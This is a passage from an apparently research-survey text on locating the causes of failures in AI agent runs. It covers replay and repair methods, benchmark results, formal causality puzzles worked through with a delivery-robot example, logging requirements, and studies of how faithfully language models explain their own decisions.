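In one example, an agent has to find the political party of Hawaii's sixth governor. Its first search finds a passage that identifies the governor as Linda Lingle but doesn't give her party. The agent puts her name in its next search and finds the answer. The passage is useless by itself for answering the question, but the agent needs it to know what to search for next. Mukhopadhyay and colleagues call such a passage bridge evidence.

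Researchers measured how useful each passage was to an agent's run by combining three effects of deleting it: a worse final answer, a worse next search and more turns. They compared this with how much the passage helped a model that read it alone. Across 23,322 observations from a sample of 1,000 questions, the correlation between the two measures was −0.026, practically zero. They classified 35.7% of the passages as bridge evidence, which helped the run but not the model that read the passage alone.

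As the researchers point out, that percentage is less informative than it looks. Only 3.3% of passages helped the separate reader and 36.9% helped the run, so 35.6% would count as bridge evidence even if the two were unrelated. When the researchers used search-engine scores instead of a reader, the figure was 27.2%, and the same calculation gives 27.1%.

It is also unclear how many of these passages the agent needed. On average, deleting a passage made the final answer slightly better, by 0.02 on a scale from 0 to 1, although the agent took 0.13 more turns. Any small change to the text can change what an agent does next, and some replays will turn out worse by chance. Replays that delete an irrelevant passage would show how often this happens.

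Another of their tests does support the explanation in the Lingle example. Names and topics that distinguished relevant passages from irrelevant ones appeared in the agent's next search 6.1% of the time, compared with 1.5% for those found only in irrelevant passages. But the distinguishing names and topics were not consistently more likely to appear when they came from bridge evidence.

### Causing a failure or being able to prevent it

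Bonagiri, Borkar and colleagues (2026), in *CausalFlow*, neither redraw nor delete steps. They ask a language model to correct them. For each step of a failed run, the model writes three edits, and the step's causal responsibility score is:

CRS(s) = 1 if at least one edit to s makes the run succeed, and 0 otherwise

If several edits work, the method keeps the one most similar to the original, as a minimal repair. Similarity depends mainly on how many tokens match at the same position, so inserting one word at the start of a sentence can count as a nearly complete rewrite.

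| Task | Failed runs | Repaired |
|---|---|---|
| school mathematics | 330 | 52% |
| programming | 488 | 41% |
| difficult web questions | 146 | 22% |
| medical web questions | 335 | 44% |

In total, the method repaired 555 of 1,299 failures. A rival method that let the model criticize and rewrite its whole answer repaired 80% of the programming failures, much more than the first method, but only 3% to 17% of the failures on the other tasks.

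Some of these successes are doubtful. The researchers tested only the programming repairs by running the result. For the other tasks, a language model predicted or graded the outcome. The researchers also checked a sample of the web repairs by hand and, of those they could judge, accepted 91% for the difficult questions and 86% for the medical ones. The model that wrote the edits also saw the correct answer, though it was told not to use it directly. Without the answer, the share of edits that worked fell from 63% to 41% on the difficult web questions and from 65% to 59% on the medical ones, but did not fall on mathematics or programming.

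A change that actually repairs the run may not identify what went wrong. Suppose an agent correctly works out at step 4 that some pencils cost $6, then adds $6 and $9 at step 5 and gets $14. Correcting the sum at step 5 would fix the run, but so would adding "and the total is $15" to step 4. Both steps get a score of 1, although only step 5 contained a mistake.

Step 4 even passes the but-for test if we allow any alternative. By the same reasoning, everyone who could have cleared the corridor but didn't was a cause of the delivery robot's detour. A useful test has to restrict the alternatives, for instance to actions the agent might have taken or to corrections of an actual error.

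This problem is not rare. In a follow-up test on 100 failed mathematics runs, Bonagiri and colleagues tried five edits at each of 825 steps. At 615 of those steps, or about six per run, at least two edits saved the run. They also report that 68% to 84% of the steps their method flagged were correct. But they define a correct step as one where some edit saves the run, and the method uses the same criterion to flag steps, so the figure should always be 100%.

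A run may also succeed on a second try without any repair. Canale and Soulis (2026), in *ReplayRCA*, measured this on simulated office tasks, such as refunding customers for late deliveries. A language model reads a failed run, picks a step and proposes one replacement action. The researchers restore the exact state before that step, make the replacement and let the original agent continue five times. They also replay the step with its original action, as a placebo:

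causal repair = success rate with the replacement − success rate with the original action

The agent succeeded 27.7% of the time when its original action was replayed at a random step. If each try had an independent 27.7% chance of success, at least one of three would succeed 62% of the time, so a score that allows three tries without a placebo would be very generous here.

The best of 13 models achieved a causal repair of 51.3 percentage points, though the differences between models were too small to rank them. In one run, the agent sent a customer an incomplete email at step 43. When that email was replaced, all five replays succeeded, compared with one of five for the placebo. Another model instead changed a refund at step 42, and all five replays failed, whereas three of five had succeeded with the original refund.

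The placebo shows that replacing a step made a difference, but Canale and Soulis are clear that the step is not necessarily the root cause. If an agent skips the refund policy at step 5 and pays the wrong amount at step 40, either making it read the policy or correcting the amount could fix the run. A paired account could treat the skipped policy as a factual cause of the wrong amount, whereas CausalFlow's score would show only that both steps were good places to intervene.

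### Asking a model to read the log

Because replays take time and computing power, many researchers instead ask a language model to read the log and name the step that caused the failure. The usual test is Who&When, a set of 184 failed runs by teams of language-model agents. Its tasks come from two collections of questions that require tools and web browsing, according to *Neglected Free Lunch from Post-training* (2026). The right answer is the decisive error, the earliest mistake whose correction would have led to success.

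Deng, Zheng and colleagues published new scores in *DeFA* in October 2026, using three recent models (GLM-5.2, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Qwen3.8-Max). Their method, also called DeFA, first maps how each step uses information from earlier ones and then traces how errors spread.

| How the model reads the log | Exact step | Within three steps |
|---|---|---|
| all at once | 15–18% | 61–73% |
| one step at a time | 22–27% | 59–61% |
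| repeatedly choosing the half with the error | 32–38% | 61–65% |
| DeFA | 49–53% | 69–72% |

A model that only reads the whole log therefore finds the right area most of the time but rarely the right step. When the benchmark appeared in 2025, the best average score for identifying the exact step was about 14%. *VERSE* (2026) also reports that reading a log identifies the kind of failure far more reliably than the step. Its method accepts a repair only if a second replay also succeeds.

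Some failures have no single step that caused them. Naagarajan and Streif (2026), in *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, replayed 596 failures by customer-service agents to look for an action that had put the goal out of reach, and found one in only 66 cases. In most of the others, the agent gave up while success was still possible, and the failure is by convention attributed to the step where it stopped. Always naming the last step is therefore correct 67% to 96% of the time in their tests. On the failures where replay confirmed a decisive step, the same rule did little better than chance.

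High scores on newer benchmarks also need careful interpretation. Who&When Pro contains runs with deliberately inserted errors, and even the simple methods in Deng and colleagues' comparison find the exact step with the error 64% to 72% of the time. But *Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026) found that in one part of the benchmark, no reasoning follows the inserted error, so choosing the last step that contains reasoning gives the right answer 99.7% of the time.

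Agreeing with other models about a step also doesn't mean that a model can fix it. In Canale and Soulis's test, GPT-6 Astra chose the same step as most other models in 87% of the runs, more often than any other model, but it ranked only eighth for causal repair.

### What a provider would need to record

An ordinary log is often not enough for a replay. Mahale lists twelve requirements, which fall into three levels:

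| Purpose | What to record |
|---|---|
| reconstruct the run | the order and type of the steps, their inputs and outputs, and the rule that determines the outcome |
| replay it with one change | the source of each random choice, the probabilities the model sampled from, the exact software and hardware, which tools are safe to run again, and the outside data each tool read |
| defend the result if someone challenges it | logs kept as long as the technical documentation, a way to join logs held by different companies, and effects reported with their signs and the number of undefined cases |

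Recording the source of randomness takes little effort if the designers plan for it, but nobody can add it after the run has finished. Recording the probabilities is the most demanding requirement. The rule about tools prevents a replay from sending a real customer a second refund.

No provider has tried to follow all of Mahale's proposals, which go further than the European Union's AI Act requires. Since 2 August 2026, the Act has given people the right to an explanation of certain decisions based on high-risk AI systems, including credit decisions. The explanation must cover the system's role and the main elements of the decision, but need not identify which internal step was responsible. The Act's logging rules for these systems do not apply until 2 December 2027. They will set minimum log contents only for remote biometric identification, and will require providers to keep logs for at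 least six months, compared with ten years for technical documentation.

Exact replay can fail even when researchers control the environment. Mahale cites an experiment by Thinking Machines Lab that sent a model the same prompt 1,000 times with random sampling turned off and received 80 different answers, because the server's changing load affected the calculations. The output of the agent's tools can also vary. *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures* (2026) reports that 70 of 94 recorded runs by programming agents replayed exactly. The other 24 included commands that print something different each time, such as a random token. The researchers excluded these runs because continuing from a different state would not have measured the recorded run.

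## When the account misstates the causal structure

A paired account can misstate what caused what even when the log is complete and the replay is exact. Its format suits changes that each have exactly one cause that passes the but-for test, but not every change does. In other cases, the causal model behind the account is wrong. Small modifications to the delivery robot can produce both kinds of error.

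### Two conditions, either of which was enough

Suppose a dispatcher can send the robot a recall signal, and the robot's first rule becomes "if the battery is below 30 or the recall signal is on, charge". At step 3, the battery is at 25 and the signal is on. The decision to charge is overdetermined, because either condition alone would have been enough.

| Battery | Recall signal | Decision |
|---|---|---|
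| 25 | on | charge (what happened) |
| 30 | on | charge |
| 25 | off | charge |
| 30 | off | continue |

No single change makes the robot continue, so neither condition passes the but-for test. Someone who relied on that test would conclude that the low battery had nothing to do with the charging. A search that also tries pairs of changes finds the last row, and the explanation becomes "the robot charged because the battery was at 25 and the recall signal was on". But the same explanation would fit a robot that charges only when both conditions hold.

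Love and colleagues include such a case in their worked examples. A variable X_c is true only if X_a and X_b are both true. Both are false, and the explanation for X_c being false is that X_a was false and X_b was false, although either would have been enough. The formal output behind this sentence is correct, because both variables would have to change to make X_c true. The mistake comes from using "and" to join the reasons as well as the changes.

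Under Halpern's modified definition, the cause here is the pair of conditions. If both conditions had been necessary, each would be a cause by itself. The 2001 and 2005 versions of the definition count each condition as a cause in both situations. *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality* presents the distinction as arguably an advantage of the modified one.

A program can make the same distinction by altering both conditions and then restoring them one at a time. Here, the robot charges again when either one returns. The explanation should therefore be:

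> The battery was at 25 and the recall signal was on. Either alone would have made the robot charge. It would have continued only if the battery had been at 30 or above and the signal off.

### A cause with a backup

Now suppose the dispatcher sends a recall only if the battery is not low. At step 3 the battery is at 25, there is no recall, and the robot charges. If the battery had been at 30, the dispatcher would have sent the recall and the robot would have charged anyway. This is a case of preemption, in which the low battery fails the but-for test even though nothing else that happened in the run could have made the robot charge.

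To apply the Halpern-Pearl definition, we raise the battery to 30 while holding the recall signal off, as it was in the run. The robot then continues, so the low battery is a cause.

The behaviour-tree search has no equivalent step. Love and colleagues only consider changing variables to values they did not have, so the search never holds one variable at its actual value while changing another. Suppose a single leaf checks for a low battery or a recall, and a user asks why the check succeeded. Raising the battery to 30 triggers the recall, so the check still succeeds. It also succeeds if the recall is switched on, or if both changes are made, so the search finds no reason. One could add the step, but the number of sets of variables to hold fixed doubles with every variable in the model.

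Preemption can also happen inside the agent's controller. Return to the run in which the battery was at 25 and the recall signal was on, and suppose the behaviour tree has a separate branch for each condition:

- Fallback
  - Sequence 1: "battery below 30?", then charge
  - Sequence 2: "recall signal on?", then charge
  - the remaining branches, as before

The tick stops at sequence 1, so the robot never checks for a recall. In this more detailed model, the low battery caused the charging and the recall was an unused backup. If we swap the two sequences, the recall becomes the cause. Both trees choose the same action in every state, so a method that uses only the policy's choice of action, such as STACHE, cannot distinguish them.

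The example of Suzy and Billy's rocks has the same problem. A model with variables only for the two throws and the bottle treats the throws alike, so *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality* adds variables for whose rock hit. Liu and Belle object that such variables seem to build the answer into the model, which they call "cheating in some sense". Their objection is strong when an analyst adds such a variable to get the expected answer, but weaker for a behaviour tree, because its log records whether the recall check ran.

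Holding a backup fixed can also produce a cause that few people would accept. In another of Halpern's examples, a bodyguard puts an antidote in someone's coffee. An assassin adds poison only because the antidote is there, and the victim survives. If we hold the poison fixed and remove the antidote, the victim dies. The antidote is therefore a cause of survival under all three versions of the definition, even though there would have been no poison without it.

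This story has the same equations as the robot's:

| Robot | Coffee |
|---|---|
| the battery is low | the bodyguard adds the antidote |
| there is no recall, because the battery is low | there is poison, because of the antidote |
| the robot charges if the battery is low or there is a recall | the victim survives if there is an antidote or no poison |

No definition based on the equations alone can classify the low battery as a cause without also classifying the antidote as one. Halpern's solution adds judgments about what is normal. One could argue, for instance, that it is normal for a robot to have 30 units of charge and no recall, but not for a person to drink poisoned coffee.

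The line between preemption and overdetermination is unsettled. Dyrkolbotn (2017), in *On Preemption and Overdetermination in Formal Theories of Causality*, defines both terms in a way that works with any theory of causality. He uses the definitions to argue for a principle that such theories should respect, and concludes that the two main theories in the Halpern-Pearl tradition violate it.

### Chains that break

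In the original run, the blocked corridor caused the robot to charge, and charging allowed it to finish its delivery. Both statements pass the but-for test. It is tempting to conclude that the blocked corridor helped the robot finish, but it did not:

| Alteration | Result |
|---|---|
| clear the corridor at step 2 | the robot doesn't charge |
| make the robot continue at step 3 with its battery at 25 | it runs out of power on the last leg, which needs 30 |
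| clear the corridor at step 2 and follow the run to its end | the robot still finishes, with 10 units left |

In *Sufficient Conditions for Causality to be Transitive*, Halpern discusses a medical example with the same structure. Billy's doctor treats him on Monday, so Tuesday's doctor does not. Two doses would kill him, so the lack of treatment on Tuesday keeps him alive. But Monday's treatment is not a cause of his being alive, because his disease was never fatal.

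Halpern also shows exactly when two links join. Suppose X₁ = x₁ is a but-for cause of X₂ = x₂, which is a but-for cause of X₃ = x₃. The first is then a but-for cause of the last if and only if there are alternative values such that:

- Do(X₁ = x₁′) gives X₂ = x₂′
- Do(X₁ = x₁′, X₂ = x₂′) gives X₃ = x₃′, where x₃′ differs from x₃

If the corridor is cleared, the robot decides to continue at step 3. With a clear corridor and a decision to continue, it still finishes, so the second condition fails. The problem is that continuing means something different in each link, since the robot continues with 40 units of charge in the first and tries to continue with 25 in the second.

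*Why so? or Why no?* (2009) offers a simpler check. It proves that, under its own definition of a cause, a chain holds if the first event can affect the last only through the middle one. The robot's chain from obstruction to delivery fails this check because the obstruction also affects the delivery by draining the battery.

Even if each event in a chain is a but-for cause of the next, the first may not cause the last when the middle event can happen in several ways. In an example Halpern takes from McDermott, a dog bites Jim's right hand, so he presses a button with his left hand instead, and a bomb goes off. The bite affects the bomb only through the button. It caused Jim to press with his left hand *rather than his right*, but the bomb went off because he pressed the button *rather than leaving it alone*. The foil changes between the two links, so together they don't show that the bite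 caused the explosion. Writing out the foil for each link makes such changes easier to spot.

Halpern suspects, from introspection and an informal poll of colleagues, that people think of causation as transitive because it usually is in everyday life. Transitivity may fail more often in agents' runs, because agents often correct for disturbances. Halpern gives a realistic example from body temperature. Hot weather warms the body, which triggers a response that returns its temperature to normal, but we wouldn't say that the hot weather caused the normal temperature. A robot that recharges after a detour also corrects for a disturbance, and a good account would state that it finished *despite* the obstruction.

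### Many small steps

Suppose a robot starts with 50 units of charge and uses one unit per move. After 21 moves its battery is at 29, so the robot charges. The paired account gives the battery level of 29 as the factual cause and a level of 30 as the minimal counterfactual. If someone asks what took the battery below 30, the obvious answer is the last move.

The last move used no more charge than the others. If the robot had skipped any one of the 21 moves, the battery would have been at 30 and the robot would have continued, so every move passes the but-for test. The behaviour-tree method can reach the earlier moves only through a long series of follow-up questions, because its model covers one tick at a time.

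The methods for histories of actions do better. The backward method first finds the move that took the battery from 30 to 29. It then finds the move that took it below 31, then below 32, and so on, until it has found all 21 moves. It is misleading only in labeling the last move the primary cause and the rest indirect. Liu and Belle's definition also includes all 21, because the shortest opening stretch that leaves the battery below 30 is the whole run.

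However, the but-for result depends on when the robot checks its battery. If it checks only after 22 moves, when the level is 28, removing one move leaves the battery at 29. The robot still charges, so no single move passes the test. Under Halpern's modified definition, the causes are now the 231 pairs of moves. Similarly, if a candidate wins an election by 17 votes to 2, no single vote made the difference, but any eight of the winner's voters could together have changed the result by switching sides.

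A list of 21 moves or 231 pairs explains very little. Dividing the credit using the Shapley value does not help either, because every move would get an equal share. It is better to cite the total and say that the robot charged because it had made 21 moves since setting out with 50 units. If the same delivery normally takes 15 moves, one can ask why this run took six more. The answer might be a detour, which no test of individual moves would have identified.

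### Missing causes and wrong links

In all of these cases the equations were correct. When they are not, even a perfect definition of a cause gives wrong answers.

A common error is to omit a shared cause. Suppose a fire drill closes the corridor and triggers the recall signal, but the log records neither the drill nor the signal. The robot charges whenever there is a drill, even with its battery at 50. Someone who learned a causal model from this log could easily conclude that a blocked corridor makes the robot charge. Love and colleagues warn that methods without an explicit causal model may attribute a decision to a variable that merely correlates with the true cause. An explicit model has the same problem if it omits the true cause.

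One way to detect this error is to put a box in the corridor when there is no drill. The robot then takes the detour and doesn't charge. The other is to run the policy on the logged battery level and corridor state. With a battery level of 50, a blocked corridor and no recall, the policy outputs a detour, but the log shows that the robot charged, so something else must have influenced the decision.

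A model can also contain the right variables but lack a link between them. Love and colleagues give an example with a small behaviour tree. One leaf chooses an action according to a variable X_d, which is always the opposite of X_b. An earlier leaf can change X_b. With the complete model, the search finds three reasons for the choice, which are the value of X_d and the values of X_b at two times. If the designers forget the link from X_b to X_d, the search finds only the first reason and can no longer trace the choice back to the earlier leaf. That reason is correct, so a reader cannot tell from the answer that the others are missing.

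Extra links are sometimes harmless. Designers who don't know which variables a leaf reads could link it to all of them. This would make the search much slower, but it should not produce false reasons, because the program reruns the leaf after each change, and changing a variable the leaf ignores doesn't affect its result. A false equation for the robot's surroundings is more dangerous. If the designers wrongly believe that wet floors double the robot's use of charge, the search may give a wet floor as the reason for a low battery. Comparing the model's predicted battery levels with the logged ones would reveal the mistake.

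### Events described too coarsely

The philosopher Bennett imagined a forest where heavy rain in April delayed a fire from May to June. Without the rain there would have been no June fire, but Bennett thought it absurd to say that delaying a fire causes it. *Causes and Explanations*, the work that set out the Halpern-Pearl definition, gives the fire three possible values (none, in May or in June), so the rain is a cause of the fire's happening in June but not of there being a fire.

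Paired accounts make this confusion likely because they list changes by step. Suppose the robot reaches step 2 with 25 units of charge and is about to recharge when someone fits an extra battery pack that adds 25 units. The robot takes the detour instead, arrives at step 3 with 25 units, and charges there. The pack is a cause of its charging *at step 3*, but it doesn't explain why the robot charged at all, because the robot would have charged at step 2 without it.

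Adding detail to a causal model does not always settle what caused an outcome. An engineer flips a railway switch, sending a train down the right-hand track instead of the left. The two tracks rejoin, so the train arrives either way. If the model has one variable for which track the train took, flipping the switch is not a cause of its arrival. If the model instead has separate variables for "took the left track" and "took the right track", we can hold "took the left track" at "no", its actual value, and ask what happens if the engineer doesn't flip the switch. The train then takes neither track and never arrives, so flipping the switch becomes a cause. Halpern again appeals to normality to reject this result, since a train normally takes one track or the other.

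This kind of reversal can go on forever. *Appropriate Causal Models and the Stability of Causation* (2014) constructs an endless series of models, each adding variables to the one before, in which the answer to "is A a cause of B?" alternates between no and yes. Adding detail is therefore not guaranteed to settle the answer. A practical precaution is to state which variables the model contains and check whether the conclusion still holds after adding others that the log records.

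### Situations the agent never meets

Some alterations are possible in the model but not in the world. Removing one of the robot's 21 moves saves a unit of charge, but it also leaves the robot short of the position it had reached. Love and colleagues acknowledge that an intervention in their model has plausible effects but may not itself be plausible. For example, their search can make the check "battery below 30?" fail while the battery is at 25.

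The problem is more serious for policies learned by a neural network. Such a policy produces an action for any input, including combinations of features that never occurred in training and never will in use. For such inputs, the answer to "what would the agent have done?" may correctly describe the network's output but reveal little about how the agent makes decisions in practice.

Love and colleagues suggest two filters for their explanations. One would favour probable states, which should help if there is enough data to estimate the probabilities. The other would keep a variable only if *every* change to it leads to the foil. Applied literally, the second filter would discard the best explanation of why the robot charged at step 3. Raising the battery from 25 to 30 makes the robot continue, but lowering it to 20 doesn't, so the filter would remove the battery.

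A safer way to produce the altered state is to change something earlier and let the run unfold. We can start the robot with 65 units instead of setting the battery to 30 at step 3, which leads to the same level and the same decision. If the two methods gave different results, the direct alteration would probably have created a state that the agent could not have reached.

### Simulating a system without finding its causes

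Many of these tests amount to simulating an altered run, so we might expect a language model that can simulate a system accurately to find causes in it too. *TempoBench* (Holzer, Fishell and colleagues, 2025) tested this with Mealy machines, simple systems whose output and next state depend only on their current state and inputs.

One example is a program that manages proposed changes to software. Each day it receives two inputs, whether the tests passed and whether a reviewer approved. On the first day both are positive, and the change moves to review, which required both. On the second day both are negative, and the program outputs "hold". But the program has only one transition out of the review state, so it would have output "hold" whatever the inputs were. An explanation that attributes the hold to the failed tests and the missing approval is therefore wrong about the cause, even though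 both occurred that day.

The researchers gave each model the machine's complete rules, a recorded run and the exact criterion for a cause. One task was to simulate the machine step by step, and the other was to name the inputs that were necessary for a given output. The table gives results for 1,500 samples. Its last three columns cover only the steps at which at least one input mattered.

| Model | Steps simulated correctly | Steps with exactly the right causes | Share of named inputs that were causes | Share of causes named |
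|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 83% | 33% | 64% | 67% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 76% | 25% | 48% | 98% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 75% | 21% | 47% | 90% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 79% | 24% | 48% | 98% |
| DeepSeek V3.2, extended reasoning | 78% | 25% | 66% | 42% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 96% | 32% | 65% | 62% |

Haiku and the DeepSeek models without extended reasoning found nearly all the causes, but about half the inputs they named were irrelevant. When models without extended reasoning got a step wrong, they had listed too many causes more than 94% of the time, compared with 75% to 84% for the two configurations with extended reasoning. These two were much better at recognising steps where no input mattered, but they missed many real causes.

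The models are no longer the strongest available, so the pattern of errors is more informative than the exact percentages. Answers in the wrong format also scored zero. Penalties for correct alternatives had little effect, since accepting every valid set of causes changed no score by more than 2.6 percentage points.

Holzer and colleagues argue that training can teach models to find causes. After a small Llama model (8 billion parameters) was trained on a mixture that included the benchmark's data, its score on steps where an input mattered rose from 0% to 15%. It had also scored 0% on simulation before training, so part of the improvement may have come from learning the format. Its new score was still less than half of DeepSeek R1's.

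An ordinary program could correct many of the models' errors. It would take the model's list of causes and try removing one input at a time, letting that input and any already removed take every possible value. If the output never changed, the input would stay off the list. In the robot's case, this would remove the clear corridor from an explanation of why it charged. But when a low battery and a recall were each enough to make the robot charge, the program would remove whichever it tried first and keep the other, so it would still need the separate test for overdetermination.

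### Diagnosing a misleading account

| Failure | Symptom | Test that exposes it | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| overdetermination | no single alteration changes the decision, but altering two conditions does | alter both, then restore each one alone | state that either was enough |
| preemption | altering the apparent cause brings in a backup | alter it while holding the backup as it was in the run | cite the cause and mention the backup, if the situation with the backup held fixed is a normal one |
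| broken chain | a disturbance appears to have helped the agent succeed | alter the first event and follow the run to its end | remove the claim, or write that the agent succeeded despite the disturbance |
| accumulation | the account cites the last of many similar steps | remove an earlier step instead | cite the total and compare it with an ordinary run |
| omitted common cause | the logged inputs do not produce the logged decision | alter the suspected cause by itself | add the missing variable |
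| missing link | the explanation stops at a variable that an earlier step could have changed | alter the earlier step and see whether the variable changes | add the link |
| false equation | the account blames a condition that has no such effect in practice | compare predicted states with logged ones | correct the equation |
| coarse description | an event that only delayed or rerouted the result appears to have caused it | ask whether the result would have happened at all | specify the time or manner of the result, and list the model's variables |
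| unrealistic intervention | the altered state appears in no recorded run | try to reach it by changing something earlier | use an alteration the agent could encounter |
| too many causes | the account lists true conditions that made no difference | let each one vary, along with any already removed | remove it if the decision never changes, after testing for overdetermination |

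## Explanations written by the agent itself

A language-model agent can explain its own run within seconds when someone asks what it decided, why, and what would have changed its decision. It may also have written out its reasoning while deciding. The model generates both texts as it generates any other text, and neither records the calculations behind the decision. Each stated cause or counterfactual is therefore a hypothesis, which one can check by replaying the run with the stated change. AXIS lets the model consult a simulator before explaining, but most self-explanations come from the model alone.

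### Two tests for a stated counterfactual

Suppose a language model controls the delivery robot and happens to make the same decisions as the original policy. After the run it writes:

> I charged at step 3 because the battery was at 25. If it had been at 40, I would have continued.

Mayne, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries*, call such a counterfactual *valid* if the stated alteration really changes the decision, and *minimal* if no smaller alteration would. The robot continues at any level of 30 or more, so the account is valid but not minimal. Other answers would have done better or worse:

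| Stated battery level | Decision at that level | Valid? | Minimal? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 28 | charge | no | no |
| 30 | continue | yes | yes |
| 40 | continue | yes | no, 10 units too high |
| 100 | continue | yes | no, 70 units too high |

An answer of 28 is false, and someone who relied on it would add three units of charge and see the robot stop anyway. An answer of 100 is true but gives almost no idea where the threshold is.

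The test needs a new conversation, because a model that can see its earlier answer may stay consistent with it. Like any replay of a language model, it also needs many runs with and without the alteration, because the decision may change by chance. Goethals, Provost and Sedoc (2026), in *Prompt-Counterfactual Explanations for Generative AI System Behavior*, therefore suggest measuring how much an edit changes the probability of an outcome. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) adds that a model's explanations also vary from run to run, so one successful test doesn't show that the next explanation will be accurate.

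Minimality is harder to test than validity because it requires ruling out every smaller change. This takes a few runs when the change is to a battery level, but a page of text has too many possible changes to test them all.

### Valid or minimal, but seldom both

Earlier studies, such as Dehghanighobadi, Fischer and Zafar (2025), in *Can LLMs Explain Themselves Counterfactually?*, had measured validity but not minimality. Mayne and colleagues measured both by making the problems small enough to search completely. Their seven models, which included GPT-4.1, o3 and Claude Sonnet 3.7, made three kinds of prediction:

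- whether a person earns more than $50,000, from age and education (1,920 possible people)
- whether a house costs more than $1.5 million, from its area and its numbers of bedrooms, bathrooms and floors (1,600 possible houses)
- whether a patient has heart disease, from age, sex, blood pressure and cholesterol (1,936 possible patients)

The researchers recorded each model's prediction for every possible input, so they knew exactly where its decisions changed. They then asked the model for a counterfactual to each prediction and calculated how far the valid ones overshot:

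excess distance = distance to the model's counterfactual − distance to the nearest real one

An excess distance of 1 equals the full range of inputs. In a separate test, they asked the model for the smallest change that would work and told it how they would measure the change.

| Result | Asked for a counterfactual | Asked for the smallest one |
|---|---|---|
| valid answers on the income task, average of all models | 97% | 36% |
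| answers that were exactly minimal, average of all models and tasks | 3% | 15% |
| o3's excess distance on income, houses and heart disease | 0.16, 0.42, 0.50 | 0.02, 0.01, 0.02 |

When models weren't asked for a small change, they often made extreme edits. When o3 had to turn a cheaper house into one worth over $1.5 million, it chose the largest house available 46% of the time, with the most bedrooms, bathrooms and floors. When asked for a small change, models made edits so small that they usually left the prediction unchanged. The small distances in the last column are less impressive than they look, because the average leaves out these failures and a tiny edit can succeed only if the input was already close to the boundary.

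When the researchers reworded the income question 50 times for Llama 3.3 70B, 91% of its invalid counterfactuals stayed invalid under every wording. This doesn't fit the explanation that the trade-off arises because the boundary moves whenever the wording changes. An inability to calculate the distances doesn't fit the evidence either, since o3 picked the nearest of four houses in all 1,000 trials.

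A better explanation is that the models did not try to predict their own decisions. In 30 samples of DeepSeek-R1 70B's reasoning, the model compared distances correctly but treated the decision as another system's. Telling it to predict its own answers raised validity only from 21% to 23%.

Training can improve the counterfactuals that models write. *Macro* (2026) trained models to prefer better counterfactuals over worse ones, and reports 12.55% higher validity and slightly better minimality. Most of the validity gain probably doesn't depend on this method, because it beat ordinary fine-tuning by only 1.3%.

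### Larger models and better-looking edits

Mayne and colleagues found no clear link between a model's general ability and its counterfactuals. Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs*, did find one, using ten open models with 1 to 72 billion parameters. Each model classified a text, edited the text to change its own answer, and then classified the edited version.

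| Models, smallest → largest | Valid edits to film reviews | Valid edits in a test of whether one sentence implies another |
|---|---|---|
| Llama, 1 → 70 billion parameters | 3% → 82% | 22% → 87% |
| Qwen, 1.5 → 72 billion parameters | 17% → 94% | 53% → 94% |

On average, doubling a model's size added 12 percentage points, but the gains were uneven. On film reviews, Llama had already reached 80% at 8 billion parameters. The study does not contradict the trade-off, because it measured how close each edit was to the original text and did not test whether a smaller edit would have worked.

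Explanations that look better can be less valid. In some of the paper's trials, the model first listed the words responsible for its answer and then changed only those. For the largest Qwen model on film reviews, this made the edits smaller and brought them closer to the words that people had marked as important, but it also cut validity from 94% to 83%. Across all the models and tasks, listing the words first made little difference to validity (63%, compared with 62%).

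All of these studies test single classifications. A paired account of a run has many entries, so it is more likely to contain an error. If each entry's counterfactual had an independent 90% chance of being valid, all the counterfactuals in a ten-entry account would be valid only 35% of the time.

### CHIVE

Another way to test an explanation is to see whether it helps someone predict what the model will do when the prompt changes. CHIVE, short for Counterfactual Hypothesis Investigation Via Edits, generates such tests automatically. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, built it to work on real conversations, in four steps:

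1. **Sample.** Collect 30 responses from the model to each prompt.
2. **Screen.** Have a second model look for unexpected behaviour and write a yes-or-no question that detects it.
3. **Investigate.** Edit the prompt in 10 to 15 ways, collect new responses to each version, and count how often the behaviour occurs.
4. **Verify.** Have a judge score how well the experiments support the proposed explanation.

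In one case, Gemma-3-27B described a small piece of code that picks a random number, and it gave the wrong range in 26 of 30 responses. The code's input names, "max" and "min", had caused the mistake, which appeared in only 1 of 30 responses after CHIVE renamed the inputs "a" and "b".

Each investigation yields claims that a particular edit would change the behaviour. A claim counts as true if the edit changed the behaviour's frequency by at least 50 percentage points, and as false if it changed it by 15 or less. The false claims are hard to spot because the investigator thought those edits were promising enough to try.

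Karvonen and colleagues asked two Qwen models, with 8 and 397 billion parameters, to explain their own behaviour. Five other models then predicted which claims were true, with and without these explanations, and the explanations did not improve their predictions. After the researchers trained the Qwen models on CHIVE's reports, the new explanations helped weaker predictors but misled stronger ones, because they contained confident, specific counterfactuals that were often wrong.

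Tools that interpret a model's internal activity didn't help either. Claude Opus 4.8, reading only the conversation, ranked a random true claim above a random false one about 81% of the time, and access to any of three such tools didn't change this figure. The tools often detected both the edited feature and the behaviour, but almost never a causal link between them.

Training models on a narrower task worked better. Models trained to answer yes or no when asked whether a given edit would change their behaviour came close to Opus 4.8's accuracy. In one test, a user's opinion about a personal dispute only sometimes changed the model's verdict, and untrained models could not tell when it had. When asked whether removing the opinion would have changed its answer, the small model always answered yes and the large one always answered no.

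However, this skill does not seem to come from introspection. Karvonen and colleagues trained two small models on data about themselves and each other, and each predicted the other's behaviour as accurately as its own. *Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* (2026) has since used CHIVE to train an observer on a harder task, predicting how often the behaviour will occur after an edit.

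### Evidence that self-explanations help

The best evidence in favour of self-explanations comes from Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*. They asked 18 models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, to make and explain yes-or-no decisions about health, business and ethics. Five other models then predicted the first model's answer to a similar case, which differed in at most two features. The score is the share of the predictors' errors that the explanation removes:

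(accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

For example, if an explanation raises accuracy from 70% to 79%, the score is 0.09 / 0.30 = 30%. The 18 models scored between 11% and 37%.

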